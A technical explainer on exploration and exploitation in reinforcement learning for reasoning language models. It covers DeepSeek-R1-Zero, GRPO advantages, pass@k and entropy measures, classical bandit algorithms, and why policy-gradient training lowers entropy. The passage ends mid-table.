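# Exploration and exploitation in reinforcement learning for language-model reasoning, and what response length shows about the balance

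## How reasoning models are trained, and what exploring and exploiting mean there

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often at great length, before it answers. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers, a program checks them, and an update makes the successful ones more likely. Training has to balance exploitation, which means repeating lines of reasoning that already earn reward, against exploration, which means trying others that might earn more reward or none.

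*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, January 2025) described DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained by reinforcement learning alone, starting from its general-purpose model DeepSeek-V3-Base. Its responses to training questions grew throughout the run, from hundreds to thousands of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning was between the right marker tags, not on length. Over the same run, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent.

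The growth in response length during training reflects both the reward and a setting that the engineers changed, and neither effect is obviously the same thing as exploration. Guo and colleagues attribute the growth "solely" to the model's own adaptation, but that claim is too strong given their own evidence. At step 8,200 of 10,400, they doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and they report that both length and accuracy jumped as a result. The word "wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000, close to when the limit was raised.

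### One training step

Researchers call this training method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. A step of the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run began with 32 questions whose answers a program could check, by matching a number against a reference or by running code against test cases. The model wrote 16 complete responses, called rollouts, to each question. The policy is the model itself, seen as a rule that gives every possible next token a probability. The 16 rollouts differ because the sampler draws each token at random from those probabilities. The run used temperature 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged; a lower temperature would favour the most likely tokens more heavily.

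The checker then scores each rollout, in the simplest case 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. A score of 1 shows only that the checker accepted the answer, as *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) stresses; the reasoning may still contain a mistake. The algorithm compares each rollout with the others for the same question and changes the policy's parameters to make the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. The cycle then repeats with new questions and the slightly changed policy. At 512 rollouts a step, the whole run used about 5.3 million responses.

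The update follows a formula known as the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} A\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $J$ is the average reward, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a rollout and $y_t$ is its $t$-th token. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction to move the parameters to make that token more likely, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The advantage $A$ is how much better or worse the rollout did than the average for the same prompt. The parameters move in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

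Where the advantage comes from depends on the algorithm. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard, trains a second network of about the same size to predict the eventual reward from a partly written response. That is a hard thing to predict for long reasoning, Guo and colleagues point out, because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the second network and uses the group of rollouts as its own yardstick:

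$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards of all $G$ rollouts in the group.

Suppose a prompt has eight rollouts and two are correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times 0.75}\approx 0.433$. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73. Each incorrect one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The two upward pushes and the six downward ones add up to zero. Other splits of the eight give quite different pushes:

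| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each incorrect one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | no signal | no signal |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

When only one rollout in a group of eight succeeds, GRPO reinforces it seven times as strongly as it discourages each failure, so rare discoveries have a large effect on the policy. When no rollout succeeds, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) object in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that are nearly always or nearly never solved, and their variant of GRPO omits this step.

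Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. If a correct response includes a 300-token false start that it later corrects, those 300 tokens get the same +1.73 as the step that solved the problem. In an incorrect rollout, the update lowers the probability of sound steps as well as the step that made the answer wrong. This lowering is called the negative gradient, and it distinguishes reinforcement learning from imitation of correct solutions, which only raises probabilities.

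DeepSeek's engineers sampled 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them across 16 updates, so the later updates in each round learned from text that a slightly older policy had generated. Clipping limits the harm from this mismatch. Once an update has raised the probability of a positive-advantage token to $1+\varepsilon$ times its old value, or lowered that of a negative-advantage token to $1-\varepsilon$ times, moving it further in the same direction doesn't improve the objective. The objective also included a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, which the engineers replaced every 400 steps so that the penalty wouldn't keep exploration too close to the starting point. Liu and colleagues drop the penalty, arguing that a rule-based checker stays accurate however far the policy moves.

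### Departures from the textbook

PPO and GRPO still dominate training pipelines, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The survey also describes text generation as a Markov decision process, the standard framework of reinforcement learning, in which an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token.

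A reasoning model typically receives its reward only at the end. It may write ten thousand tokens and then receive a single bit, whereas a video game may award points every few seconds. The next state is also fully determined by the chosen token, since appending a token to a text has only one possible result. A robot that pushes a box cannot predict exactly where the box will land, so part of what it explores is how the world responds. For a language model, all the randomness comes from the policy, and exploration only has to discover which complete texts earn reward.

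With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible responses of 1,000 tokens, so a search that started from random text would never find a reward. RLVR works because the starting policy can already solve some problems. DeepSeek-V3-Base got 15.6% on the AIME before any reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues gave 500 competition-style questions to six base models (models before reinforcement learning), sampled eight responses to each question, and judged that all six models could reach enough correct answers for training to work. One of the six, DeepSeek-V3-Base, already wrote "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem", so the reinforcement learning run made existing habits more frequent.

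Exploration therefore works differently here than in textbook methods, which often add a bonus for actions that the agent has seldom tried in a given state, an idea that comes from bandit theory. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) observes that exploration in RLVR happens over whole sequences and that the sampling temperature controls it. The policy explores by sampling responses that it already gives a reasonable probability. It exploits by shifting probability towards the responses that worked, which changes what it samples next time.

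### Two places to explore

Exploration can happen across attempts, as variety between separate rollouts for the same prompt, or within a single rollout, when the model tries an idea, checks it, drops it and tries another. Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction in *e3* and call the second kind in-context exploration. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) draw much the same distinction in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, between exploration during training and exploration by a finished model as it answers.

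Setlur and colleagues use a game called Countdown that illustrates the difference. The player must combine given numbers into an equation that hits a target. If the numbers are 2, 3 and 7 and the target is 13, four candidates are 2 + 3 + 7 = 12, 7 × 2 − 3 = 11, 7 × 3 − 2 = 19 and 2 × 3 + 7 = 13. A hypothetical policy, the *guesser*, picks one of these four at random, writes it down and stops. Another, the *searcher*, always writes them in that order, checks each against the target and stops at the one that fits.

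The guesser explores only across attempts. On average, two of its eight rollouts will be correct, as in the worked example above, and GRPO will push it towards writing 2 × 3 + 7 every time. The searcher explores within each response. Its rollouts are all identical and correct, so GRPO does not change it.

### Measuring them

The usual measure of what a policy can reach over several attempts is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. For a problem that the policy solves with probability $p$ on each independent try,

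$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. The guesser has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@8 of about 90%; the searcher has 100% on both. For a set of problems, pass@$k$ is the average over all of them. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the other half scores 50% on both pass@1 and pass@256. If a model instead has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any try, its pass@1 is only 10%, but its pass@256 is almost 100%. With a large $k$, pass@$k$ therefore measures the share of problems a model can solve when given many tries. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) use it this way in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They caution that in mathematics a response can reach the right number through wrong reasoning, and that more tries make this more likely to happen at least once.

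Pass@k also matters in training, because when $k$ equals the group size, it is the probability that a prompt's group contains at least one correct rollout to learn from. If each rollout is correct with probability $p = 0.001$, a group of 16 contains a correct one less than 2% of the time.

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. At position $t$ of a response, the entropy of the next-token distribution is

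$$H_t=-\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log \pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when the policy is certain of the next token. An even choice between two tokens gives 0.69 (with natural logarithms), and a 99-to-1 choice gives 0.06. Token entropy, the figure that training logs usually show, is the average of $H_t$ over all tokens of the sampled responses. It often falls fast towards zero early in training, which researchers call entropy collapse.

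Whole-response entropy applies the same formula to complete responses:

$$H_{\text{response}}=-\sum_{y}P(y)\,\log P(y)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}H_t\right]$$

where $P(y)$ is the probability that the policy writes the complete response $y$ to the prompt.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* warns that papers use "policy entropy" for both token entropy and whole-response entropy. By the second equality, whole-response entropy is token entropy multiplied by average length, so the two can move in opposite directions. If a policy's average response grows from 500 tokens to 2,000 while its entropy per token falls from 0.3 to 0.1, its token entropy drops by two thirds but its whole-response entropy rises from 150 to 200.

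Response length, the simplest of the measures, is the number of tokens in a response, including the reasoning, up to the token budget the developers set.

Researchers have proposed both entropy and response length as measures of exploration. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) proposes entropy because it finds that words which steer an argument, such as "because" and "however", have higher entropy than most, and that self-checking tends to appear where entropy is high. Wang and colleagues argue for length because a response of $L$ tokens can contain at most about $L$ distinct reasoning steps, and a short response leaves little room for a second attempt at anything.

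Entropy and response length rank the two Countdown policies in opposite orders. The guesser has a whole-response entropy of log 4, or 1.39, and very short responses, while the searcher has zero entropy and responses about four times as long. Here, entropy measures only exploration across attempts, and length measures only exploration within a response. Both can also rise without any exploration. A policy that writes 2 + 3 + 7 = 12 four times in each response matches the searcher's length, and one that phrases that single wrong equation in four equally likely ways has the same entropy as the guesser.

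## The trade-off in bandit problems and classical reinforcement learning

The multi-armed bandit is the simplest problem in which exploration and exploitation conflict. A gambler faces several slot machines, or arms, each of which pays out with its own fixed probability that she doesn't know. In every round she pulls one arm and sees only what that arm pays. The arm with the best record looks like the best choice, but she can find out whether another arm is better only by pulling it.

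William Thompson studied a version of the problem in 1933 with clinical trials in mind, where the arms are treatments and pulling the wrong arm means giving a patient the worse treatment. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, posed the version that most later work follows, in which a player tosses two coins of unknown bias and wins a dollar for every head. Only the total winnings count, so the player never has to declare which coin is better.

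The standard measure of a player's performance is regret, the expected shortfall compared with someone who pulls the best arm every time:

$$R_n = n\mu^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t\right] = \sum_j \Delta_j\,\mathbb{E}[T_j(n)]$$

Here $n$ is the number of rounds, $r_t$ is the reward in round $t$ and $\mu^*$ is the best arm's average payout. The gap $\Delta_j$ is how far arm $j$'s average falls below $\mu^*$, and $T_j(n)$ is how often the player has pulled arm $j$. If regret grows in proportion to $n$, the player loses as much per round at the end as at the beginning. If the player learns which arm is best, regret should grow more slowly than $n$.

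### How a greedy player gets stuck

Suppose a bandit has two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, and otherwise give 0. A greedy player tries each arm once and then always pulls the one with the higher average reward. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the better arm gives 0 on its only trial and the worse arm gives 1. The better arm's average is then 0, while the worse arm's average stays above 0 because it includes that first success. The player therefore never returns to the better arm and loses 0.1 per round on average, forever.

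The true chance of getting stuck is higher than 0.2, because both arms can also fail at first, with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the player then breaks ties at random, she stays for good with whichever arm pays first, which is the worse one about 45% of the time. These two openings alone leave her stuck on the worse arm in 29% of games, so her expected regret is at least 0.029 per round, however long she plays.

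More data does not help a greedy player, because all of it comes from the arm she already prefers. She can get stuck on a worse arm even without bad luck on the best one. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) simulates a greedy player who assumes that any untried arm pays half the time. The three arms really pay with probability 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If the worst arm pays on its first two pulls, the player keeps pulling it, and its average settles near 0.7, above the 0.5 she expects from the untried arms.

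Reacting to each result is not enough either. Robbins analysed a rule that stays with a coin after heads and switches after tails. In the long run, the rule's winnings per toss with coins of bias $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are

$$\frac{\alpha+\beta-2\alpha\beta}{2-\alpha-\beta}$$

For 0.6 and 0.5 this is 0.556, hardly more than the 0.55 a player would earn by choosing coins at random. The rule keeps exploring but uses only the result of the last toss.

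### Deciding how long to explore

An obvious remedy is explore-then-commit: pull each arm $m$ times, then play the one with the higher average for the rest of the game. An exercise sheet from the University of Mannheim gives a bound for two arms with gap $\Delta$:

$$R_n \le m\Delta + n\Delta\, e^{-m\Delta^2/4}$$

The first term is the cost of pulling the worse arm $m$ times. The second is the cost of committing to the wrong arm, which becomes exponentially less likely as $m$ grows. With a gap of 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, the bound behaves as follows:

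| Pulls of each arm before committing | Exploration cost | Cost of a wrong choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 975 | 976 |
| 100 | 10 | 779 | 789 |
| 1,288 | 129 | 40 | 169 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 0 | 400 |

The bound allows for noisier rewards than payouts of 0 and 1, so a shorter exploration phase would be enough here. Choosing $m$ is difficult in practice because the best value depends on the gap, which the player does not know until she has explored. The best $m$ is 1,288 for a gap of 0.1 and 461 for a gap of 0.2. Robbins described a similar dilemma in choosing the size of a first sample, which can be too small to be informative or so large that few trials remain in which to use the information. He thought this dilemma was characteristic of all problems of this kind.

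Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, proved that for two arms with normally distributed rewards, every strategy that explores and then only exploits is suboptimal, even if the player decides adaptively when to stop exploring. This holds whether or not she knows the gap between the arms' mean rewards. A player who can return to exploring can stop earlier, because she can still correct a mistake. *Double Explore-then-Commit* (2021) shows that a modified explore-then-commit strategy can match the best possible long-run performance.

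Robbins's solution was to keep exploring forever, but less and less often. The player fixes two lists of rounds in advance, say 1, 10, 100, … for one coin and 2, 20, 200, … for the other. In those rounds she tosses the listed coin regardless of its record, and in all others she tosses the coin with the higher average. Both coins get infinitely many tosses, so both averages converge to their true values, while the share of forced tosses approaches zero. Her winnings per toss therefore approach those of the better coin. Control engineers later used the same idea under the name "certainty equivalence control with forcing", according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Herbert Robbins* (2024).

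Robbins left open how rare the forced tosses should be. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, answered this by proving that regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of $n$:

$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{R_n}{\ln n}\;\ge\;\sum_{j:\,\mu_j<\mu^*}\frac{\Delta_j}{I(\mu_j,\mu^*)}$$

For arms that pay 0 or 1,

$$I(p,q)=p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

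This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how quickly data from an arm that pays with probability $p$ rule out a payout probability of $q$. After $T$ pulls, the results are typically about $e^{T\cdot I}$ times as likely under $p$ as under $q$. A player who wants the risk of wrongly dismissing an arm to be about 1 in $n$ must pull it about $\ln n / I$ times, the point at which $e^{T\cdot I}$ reaches $n$.

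In the example, $I(0.5, 0.6)\approx 0.0204$, which means about $49\ln n$ pulls of the worse arm. This gives 451 pulls in 10,000 rounds and 677 in a million, with regrets of roughly 45 and 68. These figures are only a guide, since the theorem concerns the limit of long games. The bound also covers only rules whose regret grows more slowly than any power of $n$, whatever the arms' mean rewards. This condition excludes rules such as always pulling arm 1, which has no regret if arm 1 happens to be the best.

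### Exploring where the uncertainty is

Lai and Robbins also gave a rule that reaches their bound. The player identifies a leader, the arm with the highest average payout among those she has pulled often, and takes the arms in turn as challengers. She pulls the challenger if an optimistic estimate of its payout, called an upper confidence bound, is at least as high as the leader's average. Otherwise she pulls the leader. The data, rather than a schedule fixed in advance, determine how often she explores each arm.

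Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, simplified this into UCB1, which pulls every arm once and then always pulls the arm with the highest index:

$$\bar{x}_j+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_j}}$$

The first term is arm $j$'s average so far. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, where $n_j$ is the number of times the player has pulled arm $j$ and $n$ is the total number of pulls. Suppose that after 100 rounds one arm has had 4 pulls and the other 96. The bonuses are

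$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 100}{4}}\approx 1.52 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{2\ln 100}{96}}\approx 0.31$$

If the first arm has produced a reward once in 4 pulls (an average of 0.25) and the second 48 times in 96 (0.50), their indices are 1.77 and 0.81, so UCB1 pulls the first arm. It would do so even if the first arm had never produced a reward, because that arm's index would still be 1.52 and the second arm's cannot exceed 1.31. UCB1 would never produce this split, because it would have returned to the first arm much earlier.

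The same bonus lets the greedy player recover from her unlucky start. Suppose the better arm fails on its first pull and the worse arm pays every time. At the seventh pull, the better arm's index is 1.89 and the worse arm's is 1.85, so UCB1 tries the better arm again. While an arm is left alone, the $\ln n$ in the numerator keeps increasing its bonus, so UCB1 never abandons an arm permanently.

Auer and colleagues proved that the regret of UCB1 after any number of rounds is at most

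$$8\sum_{i:\,\mu_i<\mu^*}\frac{\ln n}{\Delta_i}+\left(1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}\right)\sum_{j}\Delta_j$$

The gap $\Delta_i$ is in the denominator of the main term, and Auer and Ortner restate the bound in the same form in *UCB Revisited*. The bound grows as the gap shrinks, even though each mistake loses less reward, because the number of pulls needed to tell two arms apart grows as $1/\Delta^2$. Each of those pulls loses $\Delta$, so the total loss is proportional to $1/\Delta$. For a gap of 0.1, the bound is 737 after 10,000 rounds, not much better than the 1,000 that a player would lose by always pulling the worse arm. After a million rounds, it is 1,106, compared with 100,000 for always pulling the worse arm. The formula is simple and holds for any rewards between 0 and 1, but its leading constant is about sixteen times the Lai–Robbins minimum here.

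Thompson's method handles uncertainty by random draws instead of a bonus. The player starts with a belief about each arm's payout probability, usually that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures, Bayes' rule turns this into a beta distribution:

$$\theta_j \sim \text{Beta}(1+s_j,\;1+f_j)$$

In each round she draws one plausible value of $\theta_j$ for every arm and pulls the arm with the highest draw. Draws for an arm with a long record vary little, whereas draws for a little-tried arm vary widely and are sometimes the highest. In the greedy player's unlucky start, the better arm has a Beta(1, 2) distribution and the worse one Beta(2, 1). The better arm then has the higher draw with probability 1/6, so she will probably return to it soon.

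A third method, epsilon-greedy, usually plays the arm that looks best so far, but with a small probability $\varepsilon$ it picks an arm at random. Russo and colleagues illustrate its weakness with three arms. The first has paid 600 times in 1,000 pulls, the second 400 times in 1,000, and the third twice in five. The second arm is almost certainly not the best and the third might be, yet epsilon-greedy explores both equally often. Thompson sampling chooses each arm with the probability that it is the best given the evidence, which is about 0.82, 0 and 0.18 for the three arms.

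With a constant $\varepsilon$, regret grows in proportion to $n$ because the player never stops making random pulls. Auer and colleagues show that shrinking $\varepsilon$ in proportion to $1/n$ makes regret grow only logarithmically, if the player knows a lower bound on the gap between the best arm and the next. They compared the methods on seven sets of arms, averaging 100 runs of 100,000 pulls. Shrinking epsilon-greedy nearly always did best when they tuned it for the set of arms, but its performance deteriorated quickly when they tuned it badly. A version of UCB1 that accounts for each arm's variance did almost as well in most cases without tuning.

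### When rewards come after many steps

In a bandit problem, every action gives an immediate reward, and the next round offers the same choices. In reinforcement learning more generally, an action also determines which situations the agent will face later, so exploring may require a long series of steps without reward.

An agent in a corridor of 20 steps gets a small reward for every step to the left and a large prize for reaching the right-hand end. If it starts at the left-hand end and moves at random, it reaches the prize in its first 20 moves about once in a million attempts ($0.5^{20}$). If it has already learned to prefer the small reward and follows epsilon-greedy with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it steps right with probability 0.05, and the chance of 20 steps right in a row is about $10^{-26}$. Random moves, which suffice in a bandit problem, mostly cancel out here, so the agent needs a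 reason to keep going in one direction.

Count-based methods supply one by adding a bonus to the reward. The bonus shrinks as the agent returns to the same state $s$ and takes the same action $a$:

$$r^{+}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s,a)}}$$

Here $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the bonus. The formula resembles UCB's, but because the agent maximises the sum of future rewards, a bonus ten steps away can draw it through nine familiar states. In the corridor, the bonus soon shrinks at the left-hand end but stays large for the unvisited steps on the right.

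Counting works only if the agent meets the same state repeatedly. Screens in a video game rarely repeat exactly, so Bellemare and colleagues (2016) estimated counts from a model of how probable each screen is. A visit to one state then counts partly as a visit to similar states. Curiosity methods, such as the one in Pathak and colleagues (2017), don't use counts. The agent trains a model to predict what will happen next and receives a bonus equal to the prediction error, which is large in unfamiliar places and shrinks as they become familiar.

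Prediction error has a well-known flaw. If the agent comes across a television showing random images, it can never learn to predict them, and the bonus keeps it watching. Burda and colleagues (2018) proposed random network distillation partly to deal with this. They take a neural network with random weights and freeze it, then train a second network to reproduce its output on the states that the agent visits:

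$$b(s)=\lVert \hat{f}(s)-f^{*}(s)\rVert^2$$

The frozen network $f^{*}$ always gives the same output for the same state, so the predictor $\hat{f}$ can learn that output for any state that occurs often. The bonus no longer depends on how unpredictable the next state is. But a screen that shows a new image every time may still look novel.

Other methods divide exploration and exploitation between separate policies or stages instead of adding their rewards together. Kearns and Singh's E3 ("explicit explore or exploit") tracks the states that the agent has visited often enough to predict. It plans one route that earns as much as possible within this known region and another that leaves it, and it switches explicitly between them. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the states it has reached, returns to one of them and explores from there. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (Punjwani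 and Goldblum, 2026) summarises the method as first finding high-reward trajectories and then turning them into a robust policy by imitation learning. The search can take large risks because the final policy learns only from successful trajectories.

### How a policy gradient can settle on a poor action

UCB, Thompson sampling and count-based bonuses all keep a record of what the agent has tried. A plain policy gradient keeps none. It holds only a score $\theta_a$ for each action, which a softmax function turns into a probability:

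$$\pi_a=\frac{e^{\theta_a}}{\sum_b e^{\theta_b}}$$

If action $a$ earns $\mu_a$ on average and the policy as a whole earns $J$, the expected update to the score is proportional to

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_a}=\pi_a\,(\mu_a-J)$$

The factor $\pi_a$ appears because the policy learns about an action only when it samples it. The update toward a rare action is therefore small, however good the action is. UCB instead favours actions because it has seldom tried them.

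Suppose that a policy has three ways to attack a problem, which succeed never, half the time and always. The best one is rare at first. The table gives the expected push on each score at the start, and at a later point when the middling approach has taken over:

| Approach | Success rate | Probability at the start | Push | Probability later | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | 0 | 0.79 | −0.087 | 0.05 | −0.024 |
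| Middling | 0.5 | 0.20 | +0.078 | 0.94 | +0.019 |
| Best | 1 | 0.01 | +0.009 | 0.01 | +0.005 |

At the start, the score of the middling approach rises almost nine times as fast as that of the best one. At the later point, the best approach loses probability even though its score is still rising, because the score of the approach that dominates the policy is rising faster and probabilities must add up to 1. This happens even when the averages are exact and luck plays no part.

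With exact averages, the best approach would recover once the useless one had nearly disappeared. But real training relies on samples, and when the best approach has a probability of 0.01, about 85% of groups of 16 rollouts contain no example of it. If every rollout in a group takes the middling approach, GRPO's advantages add up to zero, so in this simple model the update leaves the three scores unchanged. Recovery then depends on sampling the best approach by chance, and the training budget may run out first. A language model shares its parameters across all prompts, so progress on other problems might make the rare approach more likely or even rarer.

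Entropy regularisation is the classical safeguard. Williams and Peng introduced it in 1991, in work on policy-gradient methods for optimising functions, to stop the search from converging too soon. The method adds the policy's entropy to the objective:

$$J_\beta = J+\beta H(\pi)$$

In a bandit problem, a policy that maximises this objective chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{\mu_a/\beta}$, rather than always choosing the best one. With two arms whose mean rewards are 0.6 and 0.5, a weight of $\beta = 0.1$ puts 73% of the probability on the better arm, and $\beta = 0.01$ puts more than 99.9% on it. A strong bonus therefore preserves variety, but the policy keeps receiving less reward on average than it would by always choosing the better arm.

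Mnih and colleagues (2016) brought the entropy bonus into deep reinforcement learning. They added the entropy of the current choice to each update, which discouraged their agents from settling early on a poor deterministic policy. In soft actor-critic, Haarnoja and colleagues (2018) made entropy part of the reward, so an agent also values reaching states where it will have several good options. Applied to text, this would reward whole-response entropy rather than token entropy.

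An entropy bonus prevents collapse better than it cures it. With two arms, the push towards the better one is

$$\pi_1\pi_2\,\bigl(\Delta-\beta\,(\theta_1-\theta_2)\bigr)$$

If the better arm's probability has fallen to 0.01, a bonus with $\beta = 0.01$ makes this push 46% stronger, but it is still multiplied by $\pi_1\pi_2$, so even with the bonus it is about 17 times weaker than when both arms are equally likely. The bonus also raises the probability of an action that has failed a thousand times as much as that of an equally rare action the policy has never tried. In this respect, entropy regularisation is closer to epsilon-greedy than to UCB.

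### What carries over to language models

The lock-in problem applies directly to RLVR, which "can only reinforce what the model samples", as Punjwani and Goldblum put it. The classical remedies are harder to apply, mainly because there are so many possible responses. UCB1, for example, begins by pulling every arm once, which is infeasible when each arm is a complete text.

Counting visits fails because almost no text repeats. If a policy's whole-response entropy is 150, the probability of a typical response is about $e^{-150}$, or $10^{-65}$. Even the 5.3 million responses in the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run would be very unlikely to include a duplicate. Every response would have a count of 1 and receive the same bonus, which GRPO would cancel by subtracting the group average. Counts become useful only if researchers first decide which texts to treat as equivalent, as some do for the steps within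 a response.

Curiosity bonuses that reward errors in predicting the next state don't help either, since the next state is always predictable. Random network distillation doesn't require predicting the next state, and Punjwani and Goldblum apply it to the language model's internal activations. Go-Explore's first step, returning to a promising state, is easier with text than in most environments because a model can resume from any saved partial response.

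Regret is also the wrong measure for most of this training. It suits clinical trials and advertising, where every poor choice harms a patient or loses a sale. A wrong rollout in training harms nobody, and developers judge the run mostly by the final policy. Training is therefore closer to best-arm identification, a variant of the bandit problem in which the player explores, names the arm she believes is best, and is judged only on that answer. In the fixed-budget version, she has a set number of pulls and tries to minimise the chance of error. In the fixed-confidence version, she has a permitted chance of error and tries to use as few pulls as possible.

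Maximising reward and identifying the best arm call for different behaviour. Suppose a player has 2,000 pulls of two arms with average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5. If she divides them equally, the worse arm ends with the higher average with a probability of about 3 in a million, by the usual normal approximation. If she pulls the worse arm only 372 times, as the Lai–Robbins formula suggests for low regret, the probability of that error is about 1 in 4,000. She loses 100 units of expected reward with the equal split and 37 with the unequal one. A player judged only on her final answer should accept the larger loss, and by the same logic a training run can tolerate many more failures than a clinical trial.

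Exploration still uses compute with every sample. A failed rollout of 30,000 tokens takes as much compute to generate as a successful one of the same length. The budget is a number of tokens, so longer responses leave room for fewer samples.

In best-arm identification, the player can also keep pulling an arm that she would never recommend as her final answer. Standard RLVR does not separate sampling from the final answer, because the policy that generates the rollouts is the one that developers will eventually release. Each update that makes a successful approach more likely in the finished model also makes the alternatives rarer in the next batch of rollouts. Exploitation therefore begins with the first update, although the reward earned during training has no value in itself. Punjwani and Goldblum restore that separation by training explorer models, then training a separate student on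 the explorers' correct solutions.

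## Why policy-gradient training lowers entropy

Rewarding a response makes a policy more certain if the response was already likely, and less certain if it was rare. In RLVR, likely responses earn most of the rewards, so token entropy usually falls. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) expresses this relationship as a formula, adapting a proof by Jiacai Liu.

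### A formula for the change in entropy

Consider a single position in a response, where the actions are the possible next tokens. The policy is a softmax over their scores $z_a$, called logits, and gives each action $a$ the probability $\pi_a$. Raising the logit of action $b$ makes $b$ more likely and every other action less likely:

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi_a}{\partial z_b}=\mathbf{1}[a=b]-\pi_b$$

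The term $\mathbf{1}[a=b]$ is 1 if $a$ and $b$ are the same action and 0 otherwise. Putting this into the definition of entropy shows how the entropy $H$ responds to a single logit:

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_b}=-\pi_b\,(\log \pi_b+H)$$

Because $-H$ is the average of $\log\pi_a$, the bracket is the log-probability of $b$ minus that average. Raising an action's logit therefore lowers entropy if the action's probability is above $e^{-H}$ and increases it if the probability is below.

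A real update changes all the logits at once. If the changes $\Delta z_b$ are small, their effects approximately add up:

$$\Delta H\approx-\sum_b \pi_b\,(\log \pi_b+H)\,\Delta z_b=-\text{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\bigl(\log \pi_a,\;\Delta z_a\bigr)$$

The covariance is positive when the actions that gain most from the update tend to be those that were already likely. Entropy then falls.

The size of $\Delta z_a$ depends on the algorithm. With learning rate $\eta$, the plain policy gradient changes each logit by $\eta\,\pi_a A_a$, where $A_a$ is the action's advantage. This is the same push as in the softmax bandit. The natural policy gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change, removes the factor $\pi_a$ and changes each logit by $\eta A_a$. The two results are

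$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\text{Cov}\bigl(\log \pi_a,\;\pi_a A_a\bigr)\quad\text{(plain)}\qquad \Delta H\approx-\eta\,\text{Cov}\bigl(\log \pi_a,\;A_a\bigr)\quad\text{(natural)}$$

The derivation assumes a "tabular" softmax, in which every action in every context has its own logit, whereas a language model shares its parameters across contexts. The derivation is also a first-order approximation, accurate only for small steps, and it leaves out clipping. To get from a single position to the average over all text, Cui and colleagues also ignore how an update changes which texts the policy writes.

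### Three actions, one of them correct

Suppose three actions have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of about 0.80 nats. With $\eta=1$, the natural policy gradient multiplies each probability by $e^{A_a}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. The one correct action earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. If the most likely action is correct, the average reward is 0.7, so that action has an advantage of +0.3 and the others have −0.7.

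| Correct action | Probabilities after the update | Exact entropy | Entropy by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one at 0.7 | 0.86, 0.09, 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
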